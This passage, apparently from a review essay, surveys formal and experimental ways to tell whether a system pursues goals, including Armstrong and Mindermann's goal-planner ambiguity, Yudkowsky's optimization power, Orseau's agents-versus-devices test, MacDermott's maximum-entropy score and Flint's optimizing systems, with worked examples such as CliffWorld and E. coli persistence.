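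The definition is also too strict for most real systems because it requires exact use of Bayes' rule, which people and trained networks at best approximate. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism.

### Goals and competence

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, usually by assuming that the system pursues the goal well, with at most random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what can be inferred without that assumption. They separated the goal, expressed as a reward for each action in each situation, from the planner, which turns the goal into a policy and may be good, bad or perverse.

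Consider a program that always shows a user the angriest post available. At least three combinations of goal and planner produce this policy:

| Reward for an angry post | Reward for a calm post | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Picks the post with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the post with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Picks the angry post whatever the rewards |

The program either wants anger and is good at getting it, or wants to avoid anger and always makes the worst choice, or wants nothing. Watching it for longer cannot show which is true, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy when given that reward function.

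The second row looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor cannot rule it out if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. Running the planner on the goal gives the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that already contains the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the combinations in the table, so they are all close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both goal and planner also takes very little code, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a goal from its opposite.

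They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the silly ones. A full account of a human planner would have to include biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on measuring an explanation's length in a reasonable programming language.

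People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot have learned these from observation alone. Assumptions that work for people may not work for a market. An observer has to decide how competent a system is before she can infer its goal from its behaviour.

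### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer may be unable to predict what a system will do in a new setting, even if she knows the system's goal and it chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.

In one thought experiment, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on hidden differences between patients. In the setting where the AI learned, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI knows exactly how both treatments perform there, so it prefers B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had.

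Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both fit the original data perfectly. In one, B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The models differ because the original data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new blood pressure. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so she cannot predict which treatment it will choose. The uncertainty here is about what the AI believes, whereas the program trained in mazes with red doors was unpredictable because its goal was uncertain.

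Behaviour still provides some information. Bellot and colleagues calculate from the original data that the AI must believe B's success rate among the new patients is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than A's. Without any data, the difference could be from −100 to 100 points. In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule out a decision, which could be valuable if that decision is dangerous. Data from several settings in which experimenters have fixed different variables can narrow the range further.

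The range widens again if the observer is unsure of the goal. The AI might care about its own notion of health instead of the official measure. Suppose the observer knows only that when the official measure shows a healthy patient, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −40 points to −64. If she knows nothing about how the two notions are related, it falls to −100, and the data are useless. The data are also useless if the AI learns that some part of its environment has changed and the observer doesn't know how it changed.

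### What competence proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the system's behaviour alone. The observer infers the environment from the system's policy and a set of goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the environment. The observer knows what the system is trying to do because the system accepts goals on request.

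The method resembles offering somebody bets to find out what they believe. Suppose a robot has to open a door that sticks, and an observer wants to know how likely the door is to open on each push. She gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then open the door on at most six of its next ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it on more than six. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so a competent robot presses red. The observer then repeats the offer, replacing six with seven. The chance of at most seven openings is about 62%, so the robot now presses green. The switch at seven out of ten suggests a probability of about 0.7. More pushes give a more precise answer, and the observer can do the same for every action in every situation.

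The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the state of the environment fully and does not act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short: on every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action really leads to a given result with probability *P*, the observer can estimate *P* with an error of at most

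√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. Even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue such long goals. But an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned much about it. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough model from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its first action.

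They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not need the assumptions of full visibility and fixed behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomize their actions and see only part of their environment, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could press each button half the time and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that far fewer goals are enough for agents that do not randomize.

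The result for partly visible environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. It uses all its knowledge to choose which button to press. After that, its best strategy is to wander at random until it reaches the right place, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if speed mattered.

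These theorems aren't trivial, because the goals are fixed in advance and the agent has to succeed in the real environment rather than in an invented world of the kind McGregor and colleagues use. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which many people take to show that any controller of a system must contain a model of it. They read that theorem as showing only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that always takes the same action.

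However, the theorem shows only that a system needs a model of the world to do what it is asked. It doesn't show that the system has goals of its own or uses the model to plan. The theorem applies most naturally to AI agents that follow instructions, since nobody can instruct a market to achieve a particular outcome in more than six of its next ten attempts.

### Ways out of triviality

One remedy is to choose a few goals in advance, such as profit or the time users spend watching, and measure how well each one predicts the behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues do. However, a low score is evidence only that the system isn't pursuing the goals tested.

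The observer can also rule out goals that reward the system's own actions directly, as the trivial utility function did. If utility can depend only on the temperature of the room, a heater that switches on and off according to the digits of pi no longer maximizes any nontrivial goal. At the same temperature it sometimes heats and sometimes does not, and both choices could be optimal only if they served the supposed goal equally well. But actions leave traces that a utility function can reward instead. If the heater keeps a log and the observer counts the log as part of the world, the utility function can reward whatever entries the heater writes, which makes the goal trivial again.

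An observer can also penalize complicated goals. A utility function that lists a chess program's move in every position is enormous, whereas "win the game" is short. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits how she can do this. If she penalizes only the goal and leaves the planner free, the constant goal scores best, because the planner can hold all the complexity. She has to fix the planner first, for instance by assuming that the system is reasonably competent. The penalty also helps little with a system as simple as a thermostat, whose goal is no shorter than its rule.

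Finally, the observer can intervene. Changing the inputs and recording the responses can rule out many ordinary hypotheses, but the theorem of McGregor and colleagues still applies, because it assumes an observer who already knows the response to every possible input. She learns something new if she changes what the system's actions lead to and then lets it adapt, either by retraining it or by allowing its designer to revise it. For example, suppose a thermostat's designer would have reversed the wiring if the switch had cooled the room instead of heating it. That is evidence of a goal that the thermostat's policy alone could not provide.

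## Scores computed from observed behaviour

Researchers can record what a system does and calculate how much better a particular goal accounts for the record than some alternative does. This is much easier than rebuilding the system to see whether it adapts, which nobody can do with a market. Researchers have proposed several formulas for the calculation, which differ mainly in the alternative they use. It may be a random outcome, a random policy, a rule stated without a goal, or blind guessing.

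### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a formula that uses only the outcome. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the observer first ranks all possible outcomes by how well they serve the supposed goal. She then gives each outcome the probability it would have if no optimizer were at work. Finally, she adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

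optimization power = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability of an outcome at least as good).

Suppose a pricing program can choose any of 1,024 prices, all equally likely without an optimizer, and the supposed goal is profit. If the program picks the most profitable price, only one price in 1,024 is at least as good, so its optimization power is 10 bits. The fourth-best price would give 8 bits, a price halfway down the ranking 1 bit, and the worst price 0 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many prices are at least as good as the one chosen.

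The score depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the probabilities without an optimizer. Suppose the shop's staff had already ruled out all but 16 prices. The program picks the same price as before and earns the same profit, but its own score is now only 4 bits, for choosing the best of 16. The other 6 bits are due to the staff, so 10 bits is still the correct score for the shop as a whole. The baseline for a whole market is hard to choose, because nobody knows what prices would be if no buyer or seller were trying to do well.

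People also tend to use their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that a solution can seem unimpressive because it is obvious to a person, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find it. An observer who thinks this way could overlook an optimizer that very reliably does things people find easy.

Yudkowsky treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. One reader objected in the comments that this repeats a common mistake with statistical significance tests. The outcome is strong evidence only if it is much more probable with an optimizer than without one. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. Likewise, seeing the fourth-best price chosen would rule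 out a program that always finds the best one, even though that choice scores 8 bits. The objection is correct, so an observer needs some idea of how an optimizer would behave.

The observer also needs to know the goal. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion. If she decides afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence, she will calculate 30 bits of optimization power, which is the triviality problem again. Yudkowsky's remedy is to subtract the evidence she uses to work out what the goal is and how powerful the optimizer is, and count only the rest as support for the claim that there is an optimizer. Specifying the sequence of tosses takes all 30 bits, leaving no evidence for an optimizer.

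A coin that always lands heads is different, because "all heads" takes very little to specify. But we don't need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, since "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Yudkowsky thinks that a goal is the better explanation when disturbances make a system's intermediate steps hard to predict but it still ends up in the same small set of outcomes. A strong chess program is an example. Its opponent can disturb the game in many ways, and most spectators can't predict the program's next move, but they can predict that it will win.

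Optimization power measures how small a target the optimizer hit, regardless of the effort or ingenuity involved. Another commenter compared an optimizer that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many hills. If the landscapes are the same size, both achieve the same number of bits, although the second task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a search depends on who is searching, and that he was only measuring the size of the target. A third commenter asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Leaving out effort and ingenuity is useful for detecting optimizers in unfamiliar systems, since a market that pushed prices to an improbable level would score highly even if nobody in it had planned anything. But Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real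 problems, and offers the formula as an ideal to approximate.

### Comparing whole policies

A single outcome can be a matter of luck. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, compare policies instead. They judge each policy by how well it should be expected to do, given a goal and a set of beliefs about the world. The observer imagines drawing policies at random from some baseline distribution and asks how often one would do at least as well as the policy she is studying:

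score = −log(probability that a random policy does at least as well).

A thermostat that registers eight temperatures and can turn the boiler on or off at each has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible policies. Only one of them heats the room at every temperature below the target and at none above it. If all policies are equally likely, the thermostat scores 8 bits. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. "On below 20 degrees, off above" is a very simple policy, and if the baseline produced it one time in eight, the thermostat would score only 3 bits. The lower score fits the earlier finding that assuming a goal hardly improves predictions of a thermostat.

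This formula takes the goal as given. An observer who has to guess the goal could invent one that only the observed policy satisfies, which would make the policy seem extremely rare. Kosoy prevents this by subtracting the complexity of the goal from the score. Suppose that any program able to play chess as well as the one under study must be at least 8,000 bits long, and that describing the rules of chess and the aim of winning takes 1,000 bits. A baseline that favours short programs would produce a program that good about once in 2<sup>8000</sup> draws. The score is then 8,000 bits minus 1,000 for the goal, or 7,000. The invented goal of "playing exactly these moves" takes about 8,000 bits to describe, so the score for that goal is roughly zero.

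These figures make sense only if complexity includes computing time as well as program length. A short program can play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but it would take impractically long to choose a move. If complexity measured length alone, brilliant chess would not be rare, and a brilliant chess program would score almost nothing.

The score is mainly of theoretical interest because no general method can find the shortest program that does a given job, and because Kosoy and Appel assume that the observer has the source code of the program she is evaluating. In their theory, the program is part of the physical world it acts on, and its goal can refer to its own code, as a selfish program's goal would.

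### Agents and devices

An observer can also compare a goal-based explanation of a system's behaviour with one that involves no goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two competing predictions and use Bayes' rule to decide between them. They call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs best explains its behaviour, and an agent if the pursuit of a goal explains it best.

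Orseau and colleagues give the example of a falling stone. Saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. They also consider the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The network can play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues would therefore call the network an agent. The same reasoning applies to Block's lookup table, even if they plan little or not at all.

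The method has four steps:

1. The observer lists possible devices, gives each a prior weight, and calculates how probable each one makes the system's actual outputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is the likelihood of the behaviour if the system is a device.
2. She does the same for a list of agents, each with its own goal. To find out what an agent would do, she has to work out the best action for its goal in every situation.
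3. She assumes that the system is equally likely to be a device or an agent before she sees any behaviour.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then the agent likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and remembers only its last move, which gives 24 contexts. It assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, different devices. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons. At each step it makes a best move towards its balloon, except that it errs at some fixed rate. The observer doesn't know the error rate, so she averages over all rates from 0 to 1. Devices can make errors too.

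For example, suppose the triangle moves 20 cells down a straight corridor towards the red balloon, away from the others, and the context is the same at every step. The device likelihood is 1/1,771, because the observer starts with no reason to expect "keep going" rather than any other move in that context and learns it only gradually. Under the goal of reaching the red balloon, the same moves have a probability of 1/21. Since there are four possible goals, the agent likelihood is about 1/84, which is 21 times the device likelihood. A route with several turns would usually favour the agent even more, because the observer would have to learn how the device responds to each new context, whereas the goal already predicts the turns.

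Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is lower when the predictions are better. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
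| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that runs in circles, the odds are more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are over 900 to one in favour of an agent, although a device still predicts its path fairly well. The slow route to the blue balloon is the most encouraging result. The triangle takes nearly twice as long as it needs to, but the method still finds the goal, apparently because the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple device would probably miss it.

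The triangle that turns at walls shows how much the result depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple reaction to walls accounts for its behaviour without any intention, though they acknowledge the temptation to say that it wants to avoid them. The agent figure of 45.55 shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. It doesn't test whether the triangle wants to avoid walls, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

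Another limitation is that the method allows only two descriptions, even when neither is any good. It gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device. But an observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would get a negative log likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either figure in the table. The 92% alone doesn't show this, so the likelihoods should always accompany the verdict.

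In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another before reaching it. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal predicts this badly, scoring 92.14 against 64.49 for a device, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals, with a probability that shrinks over time, and its score improves to 30.30. This change is reasonable, since people change their minds too, but it switches the verdict from device to agent when the behaviour is the same.

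Orseau and colleagues would ideally consider every possible device and weight each one by the shortness of its program, regardless of how long it takes to run. But one short program can take any goal and work out the best actions for it. Any agent is therefore also a device with an only slightly longer description, so the agent likelihood can never exceed the device likelihood by more than a fixed factor, however purposeful the behaviour looks. Penalizing slow programs loosens this limit, but the penalty applies to the devices' computation and not to the agents' planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing complicated goals. They accept that the result is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

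### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. This method does not require a list of alternative devices, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than classifying the system as an agent or not.

To predict what a system with a given goal will do, the observer has to assume something about its competence. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence, from the worst possible performance to the best. At each level they take the most random policy that performs exactly that well. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The idea is to assume that the system is this good at pursuing the goal and nothing else about it. For a single decision, these policies have a simple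 form:

probability of an action ∝ exp(*β* × expected utility of the action).

The number *β* represents the system's competence. When *β* is zero, the system chooses at random, and as *β* grows, the system chooses the best action more reliably. A negative *β* describes a system that tends to choose the worst action. The observer picks the *β* that best predicts what the system does. She then takes the average logarithm of the probabilities that this *β* gives to the system's actions and subtracts the same average for random guessing. If there are several decisions, she adds up the differences.

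MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to *β* = ln 2. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

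An 80% success rate scores little more than a quarter of the maximum because the score measures how predictable the mouse is, not how much cheese it gets. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum also rises with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for a mouse with ten such choices, so scores from different problems are not directly comparable.

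The choice of units for utility makes no difference. If getting the cheese has utility 2 instead of 1 and missing it has utility −2 instead of −1, the observer halves *β* and makes the same predictions. The units would matter if she fixed *β* at 1, as researchers in effect often do when they put a utility function into the standard formulas of inverse reinforcement learning. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability would then improve from −0.13 to −0.018 only because the utilities had doubled.

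The score is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect. If a mouse always moves left at full moon, its movements are easy to predict from the moon, but its score for trying to change the moon is still zero. No policy the mouse could follow affects the moon, so the observer may only use the most random policy to predict its movements, and that policy does no better than guessing.

### When the goal is unknown

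Often the observer suspects that a system has a goal but does not know exactly what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The observer then chooses the variables that the goal might concern, such as users' preferences, calculates the score for every utility function of those variables, and takes the highest. This is easy for the mouse, which can only want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to represent the utility function and adjust it to maximize the score. The search may miss the best utility function, so the true score could be higher than the one it finds.

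MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions are connected to a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the system must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the distant one, provided the observer allows every utility function in both cases. This could save an observer a lot of waiting. For instance, if a recommender could affect next year's subscriptions only by changing users' tastes this month, any sign that it was steering towards subscriptions would also show up as steering of tastes.

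Both versions of the score were tested on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for being in the top right corner. The top-row squares between the corners are a cliff, where it loses 10 points, and it loses 1 point anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up, so walking along the row just below the cliff is risky.

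In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made some fraction of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 when the observer had to search for a goal. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were below 0.1. The scores fell as the agent became more random, as they should.

However, the score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, given that an agent that made no random moves scored 37.8 for the same goal. This is probably because the formula models a competent agent as one that sometimes makes small errors but almost never steps off a cliff, whereas an agent that errs at random steps off a cliff as readily as it makes any other mistake. To allow for such blunders, the observer has to assume that the agent is much less competent, and then she predicts all its good moves less well. Real systems may well have rare but terrible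 failures, and this score could make them look far less goal-directed than they are.

In the other experiment the agent always followed the best policy, but MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to two, three and four. The score for the true goal was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. It fell because more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. Optimization power is based on the same reasoning. This reasoning does not explain the small rise from three squares to four.

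When the observer had to search for the goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so it looked like an agent whose goal was only those squares. An observer who had never seen the true goal would have described the behaviour well but inferred too narrow a goal. With one goal square, the search produced a score of 34.3, slightly below the true goal's 37.8, so it had probably missed the best utility function.

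*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system is from an "ideal" agent, one driven by curiosity and by control over its surroundings. The method converts the reward functions of both to a standard form and then compares them. The paper does not test the measure on any system.

### Access, variables and changes of setting

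MacDermott and colleagues could run their experiments on a laptop because CliffWorld has only 40 squares, but they warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems. The observer also needs access to the environment. She can estimate what a system does from records of its behaviour, but she has to try out other policies to learn what a competent system *would* do. The company that runs a recommender system could do this, at least with simulated users, but an outsider with only a log of recommendations could not, and neither could anyone studying a national market.

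The choice of variables matters even more. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, every system that does not act at random gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues leave those actions out. They point out that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little, because the text is its action. The observer has to decide what effect the text might be meant to have, perhaps on a reader's opinions or on the files in a shared folder, and measure that. If she leaves out the variable the system is optimizing, the score may be misleadingly low.

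The score describes a system only in the situations where the observer has seen it. MacDermott and colleagues note that two policies can be almost identical and still get very different scores. Even if they differ only in their first move, that move may lead one to a part of the environment with plenty of opportunity to pursue a goal and the other to a part with none. The score also cannot distinguish a goal from something that always accompanied it. The program that learned to find doors in mazes where every door was red would score equally well for seeking doors and for seeking red things until it was observed in a maze with a door of another colour.

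Kenton and colleagues make the related objection that such scores count accidental optima, such as the rock that happens to fit the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that recalculating the score after deliberately changing the system's surroundings might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

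## Experiments that disturb the system

Scores computed from recorded behaviour apply only to situations in the record, but an experimenter can create new situations. The simplest approach is to knock a system off course and see whether it returns. A more demanding one is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it starts to act differently.

### Correcting errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable concept in the study of animals and machines. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

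"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls an object's behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching another object. A clock does not qualify because, although somebody built it for a purpose, its hands do not move towards any final position. A gun does not qualify either, since a person can fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target does qualify, because it uses negative feedback, meaning that it uses its remaining error to correct its movements.

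One way to test for goal-directed optimization is to disturb the system and see whether it compensates. If a target ship moves, a homing torpedo turns to follow it, whereas a bullet carries on to where the ship used to be. A clock doesn't compensate either, so if someone pushes its minute hand back ten minutes, it stays ten minutes slow.

The timing of the disturbance matters. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that it probably can't use sight to correct the movement once it has begun. An experimenter who moved the frog during the strike would see the snake miss and might wrongly conclude that it wasn't trying to catch the frog. She would need to move the frog earlier, while the snake was still taking aim.

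A system can also correct its errors and still fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient clearly has a goal, so an experimenter should look at the system's corrections as well as whether it reaches the goal.

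### Targets and basins

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever is doing the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the estimate to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If somebody changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important number this way.

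Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but the basin for the code in the essay is smaller. At each step, the code replaces the estimate *x* with *x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2). An estimate of −1 eventually leads to −1.414, the negative square root of 2. An estimate of 100 leads to about −3,899 at the next step, and later estimates grow without limit. Testing only small changes would not reveal these failures, so a claim that a system recovers needs to specify which disturbances it recovers from.

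A team of builders with materials and a plan is also an optimizing system, because if somebody removes a wall at night, the builders will put it back. Billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and neither is a satellite, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. The definition also excludes the bottle cap, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

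Yudkowsky's optimization power measures how improbable an outcome is, whereas Flint looks at whether the system would still reach that outcome after a disturbance. Flint's test therefore doesn't require identifying which part of the system does the optimizing. A tree cut down at the base may grow a new trunk, but it isn't divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a liver is optimizing for its owner's bank balance. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it, just as a fuel pump is a necessary part of a car.

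The definition is convenient for studying a market, because an economist can see whether prices return to some level after a shock without working out who or what is steering them. But it does not identify where the goal comes from. It also misses optimizers that work in a single step. For example, a program that solved directly for a square root would have no running estimate to disturb.

### The ball in the bowl

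A ball in a bowl passes this kind of test. It rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it up the side, but few people would say it wants to be there.

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but considers it a weak one. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger. A barrier will stop the ball alone, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The robot also introduces new weaknesses, since changing a single bit in its memory could disable it.

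A different change to its memory could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Flint calls this property retargetability. No similarly small change would make the ball roll somewhere else, and giving a tree leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. Retargetability is better evidence of a goal than recovery alone, because it suggests that a small part of the system determines where the whole ends up. But an experimenter has to find that part before changing it.

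Philosophers have tried to exclude the ball in other ways, which Lee and McShea (2020) review in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Ernest Nagel argued that a goal-directed system needs internal parts that respond to one another, which the ball lacks. Ernst Mayr required an internal program, whereas natural laws alone govern the ball. Both criteria require looking inside the system, so disturbing it isn't enough to show whether it is goal-directed. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, propose stricter criteria based on behaviour alone. The system must begin an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances, and end the action in a way that depends on the goal, for example by recognising success or giving up. The ball seems to meet only the second requirement.

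Israel Scheffler raised the problem that some goals do not exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail, but nobody can move it to see whether they follow, and they receive no signals from it that could correct their course. When an experimenter cannot move the goal, she can instead disturb the system's information about it, for example by giving a Grail searcher a forged map.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

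Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and measure two properties of systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance:

persistence = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

*N* is the number of moves the system makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the fraction of moves that would bring it closer by chance. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1.

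They calculated this for *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where an attractive chemical became more concentrated towards one end. These bacteria swim in straight runs, turn at random between them, and run for longer when the concentration is rising. In most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04. Since *R* was 0.5, only about 52% of the moves were towards the chemical, a bias too slight to notice by watching one bacterium for a short time.

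Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid squares. It was higher within about four squares of the source, where the person could feel the heat.

Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from different starting distances. To measure it, Lee and McShea plot path length against starting distance and divide 1 by the slope. If a system always goes straight to its goal, each extra centimetre of distance adds one centimetre to its path, and its plasticity is 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for reaching one line across the channel and 0.50 for another, while the person scored 0.18.

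The bacteria therefore had low persistence and fairly high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, although they warn against comparing bacteria and people in such different set-ups. The plasticity measured for the bacteria is probably also too high, because it includes only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. This would tend to leave out long paths, especially from distant starting points. Lee and McShea, however, see no reason to expect a systematic bias from this.

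Neither experiment involved pushing anything off course. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance just leaves the system in a new place, so an observer can measure persistence by watching how the system moves from many places. This could help with systems that nobody can push, but the observer has to know the goal already. There is also no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and a ball sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl could score 1 on both measures.

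### Patterns that survive collisions

A living thing, unlike a ball, has to hold itself together while it moves. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for moving patterns that could survive collisions in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life in which cells can be partly on. Every cell follows the same rule, and a pattern moves by growing at the front and dying at the back. Small changes to the rule can easily destroy the pattern.

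Their search program chose a target position, adjusted both the rule and the starting pattern until the pattern ended up near that position after 50 steps, and then chose more distant targets. These were in an area with obstacles, which the program placed at random in each run. The patterns had no sensors, and an obstacle could affect a pattern only by deforming it, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch.

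Hamon and colleagues then tested each moving pattern in 50 runs of 2,000 steps, with 23 randomly placed obstacles and another directly in its path. A pattern survived a run if it was still a single coherent shape at the end and had not spread across the grid. They call a moving pattern a "sensorimotor agent" if it survived more than 95% of its runs.

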